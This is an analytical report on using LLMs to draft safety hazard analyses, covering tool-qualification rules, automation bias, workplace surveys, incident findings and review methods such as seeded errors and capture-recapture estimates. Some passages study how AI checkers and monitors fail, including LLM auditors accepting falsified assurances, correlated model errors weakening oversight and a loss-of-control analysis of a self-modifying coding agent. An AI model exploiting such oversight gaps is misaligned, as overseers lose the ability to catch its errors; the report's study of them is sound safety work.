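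Software researchers have been planting errors in requirements documents and code for decades to see what share of them inspectors find. Comparing a catch rate from one of those experiments with the 39% for hidden defects in the agent's code would mean very little, because a gap of 30 points between two experiments could come entirely from the choice of errors. In Dissanayake's experiment, the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, with the same agent and the same pool of participants.

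None of the three experiments tested whether people review the same document differently when they believe a colleague wrote it. Safety engineers might review a colleague's draft more or less critically than an LLM's. A reviewer who knows that a mechanical engineer wrote the pump's hazard list has a reason to check the wireless link more closely, whereas knowing that an LLM wrote it doesn't suggest where to look. But the reviewer may also find it more awkward to challenge a senior colleague's severity score than an LLM's.

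## What safety rules assume about review and what workplaces report

Safety standards require a colleague who drafts a risk assessment to be competent. If a software tool drafts it, the company needs either evidence that the tool works or a good argument that someone will notice when it doesn't. When the tool is an LLM, that someone is the reviewing engineer, and the company can usually count the review towards meeting this requirement without measuring how many errors the engineer catches.

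The credit that safety rules give to expert review is hardest to justify for hazards missing from the draft, which reviewers are least likely to notice. Workplace reports also suggest that the review sometimes does not happen.

### How review can replace testing the tool

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, has particularly clear rules on this. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch explain in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* how they apply Part 8 of the 2011 edition, which covers software tools. The 2018 edition keeps the same scheme. All three worked for Validas, a Munich firm whose business is qualifying tools, so they had a commercial interest in companies taking the process seriously.

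For each use of a tool, the company asks whether an error in the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or cause someone to miss one. If so, it lists the ways the tool's output could be wrong, looks for checks that would prevent or detect each error, and estimates how well those checks work. The answers determine a tool confidence level (TCL).

| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that a check will prevent or detect it | Level | Must the company qualify the tool? |
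|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 | Yes |

Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular use. A company can run the tool on test cases, assess how its maker developed it or rely on past experience with it, according to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021). *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that the company using the tool is responsible for qualifying it, and that the result holds for only one application. The maker of an LLM therefore can't qualify it once for every customer.

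Volvo's chain of prompts drafts a HARA table. If the draft omits a hazardous event and nobody notices, the car gets no safety goal for that event and may lack the protection it needs. An error in this tool could therefore affect safety, so the tool's classification depends on the checks on its output.

Wildmoser and colleagues use guide words from HAZOP, such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong", to find out what could go wrong with a tool's output. Applied to a hazard table, these words identify the same three kinds of error as in the insulin pump draft, and each kind needs its own check. But if the company claims high confidence that expert review will catch all three, the LLM is classified as TCL1 and nobody has to test it.

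The scheme works well for the tools Wildmoser's group had in mind. In their example, one program packs files into an archive, and another compares files to detect any the first corrupted. The comparison remains just as reliable after a thousand archives. An engineer's review isn't independent of the tool in this way, because people check less when a tool has usually been right. A company's honest estimate of high confidence in its reviewers, made in the first month, could therefore be wrong by the thirtieth draft.

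When a tool needs qualifying, the amount of evidence required depends partly on the product's integrity level, which comes from the HARA. This is circular if the tool helped draft the HARA. If an LLM rates a severity too low and the reviewer doesn't correct it, the company may qualify the LLM less rigorously because of that mistake. The company can avoid this by assuming the strictest level, D, from the start.

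### What catch rate would justify the credit

ISO 26262 doesn't translate "high confidence" into a percentage, and the detection levels that Wildmoser and colleagues assign are estimates. A company could work out a target for itself with

d = 1 − t / e

where e is the share of drafts that contain a potentially lethal error of a given kind, t is the share of signed assessments in which the company would tolerate one, and d is the catch rate it needs. Suppose it would tolerate a lethal omission in one signed assessment per 1,000.

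| Drafts with a lethal omission | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 500 | 50% |

The tolerance is invented, and some companies would set it lower. Measured catch rates are far below 99%. The doctors in the paediatric trial caught only 82% of even the unsupported additions, and nobody has measured the rate for missing hazards. With an 82% catch rate, the company would meet its target only if at most about one draft in 180 contained a lethal omission.

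The company would have to test the LLM on many products whose hazards were already known to establish that the LLM's drafts are that good. Such testing is most of the work of qualifying the tool, which the credit for review was supposed to make unnecessary. The ISO 26262 classification also leaves out e. It depends on whether a tool error is possible and whether someone would detect it, so a given review earns the same credit whether the LLM is poor or excellent.

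ISO 26262 also calls for an independent review of the HARA, and engineers test the car later, so a single reviewer is not the only protection. Two fully independent checks that each caught 82% of errors would together catch about 97%. But reviewers who start from the same draft are not fully independent, and later tests mostly check the safety goals that somebody wrote down. Wildmoser's group built software for these evaluations that counts only the strongest check against each kind of failure, which is prudent when two checks may miss the same errors.

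Automatic checks could take over some of the review work. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes letting AI tools design software, write code and tests, and carry out reviews, with only a few human interventions. Conventional programs would check the results, for example by measuring how much of the code the tests ran. Slotosch calls the idea primarily theoretical. It would be even harder to apply to hazard analysis, because a program can count untested lines of code but not the real hazards missing from a list.

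### Aviation and nuclear rules

In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to qualify software tools. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the rigour required depends on how the tool could affect the development of the software and how critical that software is. A company can avoid qualification if it verifies the tool's output by hand.

The choice between verifying the output and qualifying the tool makes sense for a code generator, because an engineer can compare the code with its specification. It suits a hazard list poorly, because checking the listed hazards doesn't reveal the missing ones. DO-330 covers software development tools, so it applies to hazard drafting mostly by analogy, but a company that borrowed its logic would have to include a search for missing hazards in verification.

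*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points out that a record of someone accepting a document does not establish that the document is correct, and neither does fixing the tool's version and settings. Fixing them makes the output repeatable, but the LLM could still leave out the same hazard every time.

The nuclear industry has detailed guidance on how people supervise automation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-0711 requires licence applicants to justify which tasks they automate, assess what their operators must monitor and demonstrate that the operators can take over if the automation fails. Stein observes that this guidance "points outward". The regulator uses it to judge automation by applicants and plant operators, not its own reviews. An official who used an LLM to summarise a plant's risk assessment would not have to meet these requirements.

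This gap has probably done little damage so far, because large-scale use of AI in nuclear regulatory review is still limited. But Stein adds that testing an AI tool when a regulator introduces it can't show how closely staff will check its output two years later. The same objection applies to the detection estimate in ISO 26262 if the company makes it once and doesn't revisit it.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

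The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide to override it. For remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

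An LLM that drafts hazard lists would usually fall outside Article 14 because it would not count as high-risk. The high-risk category covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. It also covers a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, law enforcement and the safety of critical infrastructure. An AI that controlled the insulin pump's doses could well be high-risk, but the LLM that drafted the pump's hazard list is not part of the device, and drafting documents for engineers is not one of the listed uses.

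As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the original dates may not apply.

Even if the Act covered drafting tools, awareness alone would probably achieve little. In the cockpit experiments, students who had learned about omission errors made just as many as those who had not.

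### What workers report

Safety rules that rely on review only work if the review happens. In September 2026 Tradesafe, a US supplier of workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. It published the results on 6 October, and Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) gives the fullest account. Of the 399 respondents who could see how their employer produces safety documents, 51% said their employer uses generative AI to help write them.

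People in different jobs gave very different answers about whether anyone independently reviews AI-drafted documents before use.

| Role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

The 23% is striking because safety professionals should know. In *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (EHS Today, 2026), Tradesafe's vice president, Herbert Post, suggested that leaders may presume someone checked a document while the people closest to the task know that nobody did. That is plausible, but the respondents were not describing the same companies, so the leaders in the sample may have worked for more careful employers.

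A safety professional who asks an LLM for a draft, corrects it line by line and signs it could truthfully report no "independent" review. So the figure is better evidence that second reviewers are rare than that 77% of safety professionals work where such documents go out unread. Much of the argument for trusting human review depends on second reviewers.

Human Resources Director doesn't give the number of safety professionals in the survey. A result of 23% could mean 3 people out of 13 or 30 out of 130. The margin of error would run from about 5% to 54% in the first case and from about 16% to 31% in the second. Overall, 49% reported independent review, which would be about 252 people if everyone answered. But only about 203 had said that their employer uses AI for these documents, so the question probably went to only some of the respondents.

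Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) reports that 36% of the workers had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing hazard step. It also reports that 20% had seen a bad outcome that they linked to such an error. Near misses were the most common, at 11%, and 3% reported a serious injury. These figures don't measure how often AI-generated documents are faulty or lead to accidents, since several workers could have seen the same bad procedure. Many procedures written by people are also vague or out of date. The survey can't show what share of errors was caught, because workers could report only the errors that somebody had noticed.

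Tradesafe has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells lockout/tagout devices, which keep a machine switched off while someone works on it, and Post used lockout procedures as an example of documents that need a signature. The survey also brings the company publicity, especially if the results are alarming. EHS Today then exaggerated one result. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. EHS Today reported that the other 82% said there was no such policy, although some of them may not have known.

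The survey included a small experiment on blame. Tradesafe showed respondents a safety procedure containing a mistake and randomly described it as written by a person, drafted by AI and reviewed, or drafted by AI without review. When the mistake led to a serious injury, 56% blamed the company's leaders or safety department for the unreviewed AI draft, 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft.

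Respondents were 17 points less likely to blame the leadership or safety department in the last case than when nobody had reviewed the draft, even though the reviewer had missed the mistake. If the three groups were about equal in size, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 10-point difference from the human-written version could be. Managers could therefore gain some protection from blame by having someone sign a draft, even if the signature does nothing for the workers who follow the procedure.

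### Two failures in official findings

Official investigations provide firmer evidence than a vendor's survey, but they cover far fewer cases. No investigation found so far concerns an LLM-drafted hazard analysis that a qualified engineer reviewed carefully and still got wrong. Of the two best-documented cases, one involved a failure to review AI output at all, and the other a failure to verify one false claim.

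The first is a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The owner used AI agents to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and production records that were supposed to comply with US regulations. In a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA found that the company had broken the rules by not reviewing these documents. The company had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means proving that it reliably produces what it should. According to the letter, the owner told inspectors that she hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent had never told her about it.

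This is close to a typical omission error, though the owner might have missed the requirement without AI. The company also had problems besides AI, as the inspectors found insects and filth in the building and drugs that it had released without testing for harmful microbes.

The FDA's remedy is for an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear whatever the AI produces. This would help catch incorrect procedures, but it would have caught the missing requirement only if the reviewer already knew about process validation or looked beyond the AI's documents.

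In the second case, experienced people approved a report containing an invented football match. West Midlands Police had to assess the risks of a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and gave a written report to the city's safety advisory group, which advises on safety at public events. According to the report, Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham in November 2023.

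No such match took place. The chief inspector of constabulary reported in a letter to the home secretary that one police interviewee had traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable had told inspectors and members of parliament that the force used no AI for the report. He later apologised to parliament's Home Affairs Committee and confirmed that the false result came from Copilot (Sky Sports, *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*).

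The ban on Maccabi's supporters cannot be attributed to the AI error. The advisory group decided on 16 October to give them no tickets, and the police's spoken briefings before that decision did not include the invented match. The police wrote the report for a further meeting on 24 October. The error still mattered, because the group intended to use the report to reconsider the ban.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only one, the invented match, to AI. Most of the others exaggerated the trouble at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. For instance, the report described supporters throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police knew of one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke attributes the slant to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This bias may also partly explain why the invented match stayed in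 the report.

The case is useful because anyone could have checked the claim in a minute or two by looking up West Ham's fixtures for November 2023. Engineers who skip an afternoon in the complaint files can blame the time it takes, but that excuse doesn't work here. Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, so the people best placed to verify the claim apparently never had that job.

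When the chief constable made his denial, he didn't know, or at least didn't tell inspectors, that AI had supplied part of the report. An assessor who asks a company whether it used an LLM for its hazard analysis could likewise get a sincere but wrong answer.

The inspectorate's full report followed in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that chief constables apply robust quality checks to AI-assisted risk assessments. It also recommends guidance under which event organisers and advisory groups would declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output. Reviewers would then at least know which claims to check first. Like the FDA's letter, the report responds to missing or inadequate review by recommending more review, and someone still has to test whether the new checks catch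 errors.

### An analysis that declares its use of an LLM

Researchers who use LLMs in their own hazard analyses can be more open about it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI company whose own coding agent changes its software. They looked for ways the company could lose the ability to stop or undo those changes in time. For the STPA, one LLM proposed loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, and a separate instance grouped them into general types.

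Carlucci and colleagues warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. They ask readers to treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list. This label is more accurate than those on most signed hazard analyses, and it gives the next analyst a reason to keep looking.

However, it's unclear from the warning how much was lost. The second LLM could have merged an unusual scenario into a familiar type, hiding it from readers. The statement on LLM use mentions manual review but doesn't give the number of scenarios the researchers rejected or came up with themselves, so readers can't tell how much the review changed the list.

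## Review procedures that could catch more errors, and how to measure them

A company can change how its engineers review an LLM's draft and measure whether the change helps. The most promising way to catch hazards missing from the draft is to have engineers do their own analysis before they open it, though this uses up much of the time the draft saves. Adding links to evidence or having a second AI model check the draft takes less time, but mostly helps with errors visible in the draft.

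No study found so far has tested any of these remedies by counting the errors safety engineers catch. The evidence comes from studies of people in other jobs and, in some cases, of LLMs.

| Remedy | Errors it targets | Main cost | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own analysis before seeing the draft | Missing entries, wrong ratings | Much of the time saved by drafting | People reading mammograms |
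| Links from entries to evidence | False entries, wrong ratings | Preparing the links | People answering factual questions |
| Prompts to search for gaps | Missing entries | Extra time, possible false reassurance | LLMs auditing code |
| Named responsibility | All three | Small, unless someone also audits it | Students and pilots |
| Practice without AI | All three, by preserving skill | Engineers' time | No direct test |
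| Second model as checker | Mostly false entries and contradictions | False alarms | Radiology reports, research papers and code |

### Analysing the system before opening the draft

An engineer who lists the insulin pump's hazards before opening the draft can't overlook the hot car just because the draft omits it, since it is already on the engineer's list. An engineer who has already rated the repeated keystroke's severity as 5 will also notice that the draft rates it as 2. The draft can still add hazards the engineer missed, which is why this order performs better in Siddique's model when managers don't change the schedule.

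Research on simpler decisions supports having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the LLM's draft. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites work in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), measures that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance even though people like them less, so a manager shouldn't judge the procedure by its popularity. Kunar's mammogram experiment also favoured this order, and it is closer to hazard analysis because people had to search for something.

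To limit the extra work, Stein would require an independent first assessment only for the AI conclusions that matter most to safety. A manager can do this for ratings by picking the entries where an error could kill someone, but can't do it for missing hazards, because they have no entry in the draft. A company could instead choose which parts of the system to assess independently. Its engineers might analyse the pump's dosing and wireless link without the draft, and review the draft only for the casing.

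A short blank-page session would probably preserve the hazards that engineers think of quickly, such as the hot car. It would help less with catching pump height, which few engineers would think of in an hour. Comparing the two lists also requires a safeguard, because people sometimes abandon a right answer after seeing a machine's wrong one. Requiring engineers to give a written reason for deleting anything from their own list would at least make such changes visible.

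### Links to the evidence

Stein wants every AI finding to link to the drawing, test or complaint that supports it. The charging hazard could not meet this requirement, because no drawing of a charger exists. For the keystroke's severity, a link to clinical data on overdose would let the reviewer check the evidence in a few minutes instead of searching for it.

Links from entries to their sources also help reviewers find errors that share a cause. If five likelihood scores cite the same outdated complaint report, a reviewer who groups the entries by source can correct them together.

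*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence and those that help them understand the AI. Explanations did little to help the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested links on factual questions and found that they did somewhat better, although most people never clicked one. These results fit research that Liu and Gao cite, in which explanations helped when they made checking an answer easier than doing the task alone.

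Stein would also have the AI show its assumptions and how much its conclusion depends on them. If a rating reads "Likelihood 1, assuming the alarm always sounds" instead of just "1", the reviewer can check the assumption about the alarm. However, the LLM may leave out an assumption, just as it leaves out hazards.

Following links from the draft's entries to their sources can't reveal a missing entry, so a company could also link from the sources to the draft. Someone would go through every complaint, every recall and every example in the FDA's guidance and mark the entry that covers it, and any item without one would be a possible gap. If the draft omitted the FDA's example of a pump placed too high or too low, an engineer would see the omission even if they had never thought of that hazard. This takes longer than following links from the draft, and it finds only hazards that somebody has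 already recorded.

### Prompts to look for what is missing

Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool prevents the LLM from skipping rows of its table and runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and broken links between entries. If any check reports an error, the engineer can still read the analysis but can't use the tool to produce a PDF or email it until they fix the problem or write a justification, which the tool records.

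These checks make someone deal with visible faults, but a table with no entries about the person who changes the battery could pass all eight. The reviewer also needs prompts about what the table leaves out, such as "What happens when the user travels, sleeps or lends the pump to someone?" *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an LLM's answer help them spot flawed claims. That evidence covers only claims in the text, so it is a guess that such questions would also help reviewers notice missing hazards.

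A badly designed prompt could lead reviewers to stop searching too early. In a preliminary test, Liu and Gao asked an LLM to judge 30 pairs of code samples, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. It judged 11 pairs correctly when it had notes about the code, but only five or six when it had to work through the notes as a checklist. After completing the checklist, it called more of the code safe. The test was small and used only one model, but people may also feel they have finished searching when they finish a list. A prompt that asks for new hazards seems safer than one that asks the reviewer to confirm those already listed.

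### Named responsibility and practice without AI

Stein proposes that the person who approves an AI finding be responsible for its correctness and record the basis for the judgement. Reviewers would also write down their doubts and the alternatives they considered, and managers would protect those who disagree with the AI. Accountability reduced automation bias in Skitka's study of students but not in Mosier's study of pilots, so assigning responsibility may achieve little by itself.

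Comprehension audits would test whether the responsible people understand what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes them for AI laboratories. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people who directed it, who must answer without AI. As a group, they must thoroughly understand its design and behaviour and have good familiarity with its main findings. If they fail, work on it stops until they fix the problem, and repeated failures can suspend the whole unit's releases.

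An auditor could ask the engineer who reviewed the pump assessment to justify a severity of 2 for a repeated keystroke, which would be hard for someone who had only skimmed the draft. But an engineer can understand every hazard on a list and still not know what is missing, so the auditor should also ask which hazards the engineer considered and rejected. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they know an audit may come, but they haven't tested this in a trial. Auditing only a sample of the reviews would limit the extra work.

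To preserve skills, Stein recommends regular reviews without AI, which requires keeping the older tools, data and procedures available. Some evidence from aviation supports practising with failures. Stein reports that training works better when crews experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn about them. The programmers in Dissanayake's study also caught more defects after seeing what they had missed.

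Practice without AI also shows how many hazards engineers find when they start from a blank page. A company needs that number to tell whether a draft narrows their search.

### A second model as checker

Safety documents can be 500 pages long, and a second LLM can read one without getting tired. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs review assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. The models found some real problems but also made things up and gave comments too general to be useful. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The researchers scored how coherent, useful and informative the comments were, so the results don't show what share of the flaws the models found.

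There is even less evidence on hazard analyses. Tetteh and colleagues used an LLM judge only to cross-check their tool's search for fixed patterns in the text. The judge and the search agreed poorly (0.39, where 1 is perfect), and neither provides a reliable count of real errors.

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 127 errors in 100 Chinese radiology reports and mixed these reports with 100 correct ones. The best of five LLMs, DeepSeek-R1, found 51% of the errors. In a smaller test with 64 errors, adding six example reports to DeepSeek-R1's instructions raised its catch rate from 61% to 84%.

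| Checker | Share of the 64 planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with examples | 84% |
| Two radiologists in training | 52% and 53% |
| Two attending radiologists | 69% and 70% |
| Two senior radiologists | 84% and 94% |

The model caught all 12 planted omissions with the examples and three without the examples. But most of these omissions were mismatches within a report, such as an injury described in the findings but left out of the conclusion. A hazard missing from a risk assessment rarely creates such a mismatch.

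The model then checked 800 real reports and flagged 207, of which 117 contained true errors. Other checkers produce far more false alarms. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that verified its own findings before reporting them. Verification raised the share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%, which still leaves about five false alarms for every real error. Engineers who get that many false alarms may soon stop reading the flags.

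The catch rate also depends heavily on the task. The LLM reviewers tested in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 15% to 27% of the errors planted in research papers. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a conventional program found all 553 faults planted in recorded research evidence, while two LLM judges found 62% and 58%. A company should therefore use conventional software for any check it can write as an exact rule, such as confirming that each ranking score in an FMEA is the product of its ratings.

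### When the checker trusts the draft

An LLM can also make the mistake it is supposed to catch. In October 2026, Liu and Gao reported more than 16,000 audits in which LLMs looked for security flaws in code. The LLMs also received notes from an analysis tool, and the researchers had falsified some of them. The falsified notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

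False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. After an alarm, the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it, but they tended to repeat an assurance as fact and move on. When the researchers asked one model directly whether each note was true, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that the model could usually detect false assurances but often hadn't checked them.

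Hazard worksheets contain many assurances because they list the safeguards against each hazard. If the pump's draft lists an alarm that sounds whenever the tube is blocked, a checking model may accept that claim and approve the low likelihood rating.

Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify raised one model's accuracy from 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, and the smaller gain could be chance. It worked better to add a separate step in which the model compared each note with the code, then give it a list of the notes that the code contradicted to use in the audit. In a test on new code, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could be chance. A company could similarly have a model check every safeguard against the test reports before it reviews any ratings.

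### Why adding more models helps less than it seems

Two checkers that each miss 30% of the errors in a draft would both miss only 9% if their misses were unrelated, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

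Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small models, each prompted in two ways, made up ten judges. With a correlation of 0.21, these were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were worth about 1.4.

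With that correlation, about 21% of errors would get past both of the checkers that each miss 30% (0.3² + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7). Hossain and colleagues measured how well models choose the better of two answers, so the correlation could differ for hazard lists. Changing the type of checker may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of AI judge.

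Majority voting is also a poor way to look for missing hazards. If pump height appears in only one of three models' outputs, a vote removes it. The company should keep every suggestion and let an engineer reject the bad ones. An engineer working independently may add more than another model would, since the models' errors in Shi's experiment were more closely related to each other than to people's errors.

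### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in a draft, a method called seeding, and counting how many they find. It adds false entries, changes correct ratings to wrong ones and deletes real hazards. Someone outside the review keeps a list of the planted errors. In live work, that person must also correct every planted error before anyone uses the document.

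If reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 88%. They could be missing half the errors or only one in eight. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 79%. These intervals assume that each error is a separate test of similar difficulty. Testing one engineer on 20 errors also reveals little about how well that engineer's colleagues would do.

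The overall detection rate can hide the most important weakness. Suppose the 20 errors are eight false entries, six wrong ratings and six missing hazards. If the reviewers find all eight false entries, five wrong ratings and one missing hazard, they have found 70% of the errors but only 17% of the missing hazards.

The catch rate can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers find seven real errors, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft contained about 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10 real errors, so about three remain. Replacing 0.70 with the ends of the interval for the catch rate gives a range of one to eight remaining errors.

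Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In the 64-error radiology test, 28% of the planted errors were position errors, such as confusing left with right, and 19% were omissions. Among the 117 real errors that the model found, only 5% were position errors and 48% were omissions. Without examples, the model had caught 94% of the planted position errors but only 25% of the planted omissions, so its overall catch rate depended strongly on the mix of errors. The real errors include only those the model found, but the difference in mix is large enough to make any single catch rate doubtful.

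A better approach is to reuse real mistakes. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on machine-checked mathematics, describes two experiments in which 12 and 13 professionals inspected software requirements. The researchers had put back 15 to 29 real defects per document that people had made while writing it or discovered later in development. A safety department could collect errors from its own LLM drafts in the same way. The collection would still lack errors that nobody has noticed, which are probably the hardest to catch.

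Planting too many errors also changes how people review. Half the reports in the radiology test contained errors, and reviewers who expect that many will look harder than they would after a long run of good drafts. Planting a few errors over months of ordinary work would give a more realistic detection rate, but collecting enough data would take longer.

### Estimating missing hazards from two teams

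Two teams working separately can provide an estimate of how many real hazards are missing from a new product's analysis, which planted errors can't show. Biologists use the same method to count animals, and software engineers have used it since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 24 in common. Team B found 24 of team A's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, its 30 must come from a total of 50. In general,

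N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number they share. The teams found 46 different hazards, so about four are still missing.

The formula uses the overlap between two teams' hazard lists to estimate how complete the analysis is, so it fails if both teams read the same LLM draft. They will tend to list the same hazards, and the larger overlap will make the analysis look more complete than it is.

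| | Separate analyses | Both teams read the same draft |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's hazards | 40 | 40 |
| Team B's hazards | 30 | 30 |
| Hazards in common | 24 | 28 |
| Different hazards found | 46 | 42 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 43 |
| Estimated missing | 4 | 1 |
| Actually missing, if the true total is 50 | 4 | 8 |

With the shared draft, the number of hazards actually missing doubles while the estimate falls from four to one.

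Estimates from separate teams can also be too low. If there are ten more hazards that neither team would ever think of, the estimate is still 50 when the true total is 60. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of capture-recapture was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

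El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more positive. Besides measuring how far the estimates were off, they tested whether an estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting a document again. In their simulations, Chapman's version of the formula did better than never inspecting again:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The corrected formula gives 49.8 for the separate teams, almost the same as the simpler formula. The correction matters more when the numbers are small. With either formula, a high estimate of missing hazards is a good reason to continue the review, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the list is complete.

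Someone also has to decide which hazards match. Tetteh and colleagues found that comparing entries by shared words missed many matches that comparing them by meaning caught, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points. If a comparison recognised only 12 of the 24 shared hazards, the estimated total would double to 100.

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, describes experiments at several sites in which two equally expert teams performed HAZOPs on the same unit and their findings overlapped by 80%. If each team found 80% of the other's hazards and their misses were unrelated, together they would have found about 96% of all hazards. This result is encouraging, but it relies on the consultancy's own account, and two teams with similar training and the same plant drawings could easily miss the same hazards.

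### Monitoring review over time

A single test can't show whether reviewers become complacent. Stein proposes tracking how often reviewers accept or substantially change the AI's recommendations, how often they record disagreements and how good those are, how thoroughly they check the evidence, and how many errors they catch in periodic blind tests. Independent auditors would also check whether practice sessions take place and whether the recorded disagreements are substantive.

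Stein treats a fall in reviewers' changes to drafts, or in their blind-test results, as a possible early sign of automation bias. Blind tests are the stronger evidence, since reviewers may make fewer changes simply because the drafts have improved. But small tests can reliably detect only large declines. A fall from 14 of 20 planted errors caught to 10 of 20 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 70% to 50%, a company would need about 93 planted errors in each period. Few safety departments could manage that alone, so several companies might need to share test material and pool their results.

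### What safety engineers have tried

The closest trial of a remedy in safety engineering comes from Fraunhofer IKS. Its tool gives the LLM relevant safety knowledge and pauses at checkpoints so the engineer can make corrections. In one limited manufacturing case, the resulting hazard analysis was better than an ordinary LLM's and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but it was less complete than an analysis by experts alone.

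That test combined several changes and assessed the resulting hazards, so it can't show whether the checkpoints helped engineers catch errors or better input left them fewer to catch. A useful next trial would give similar engineers the same draft seeded with errors and have half of them write their own hazard list first. The other half should get the same total time, because any advantage might otherwise come from the extra hours.
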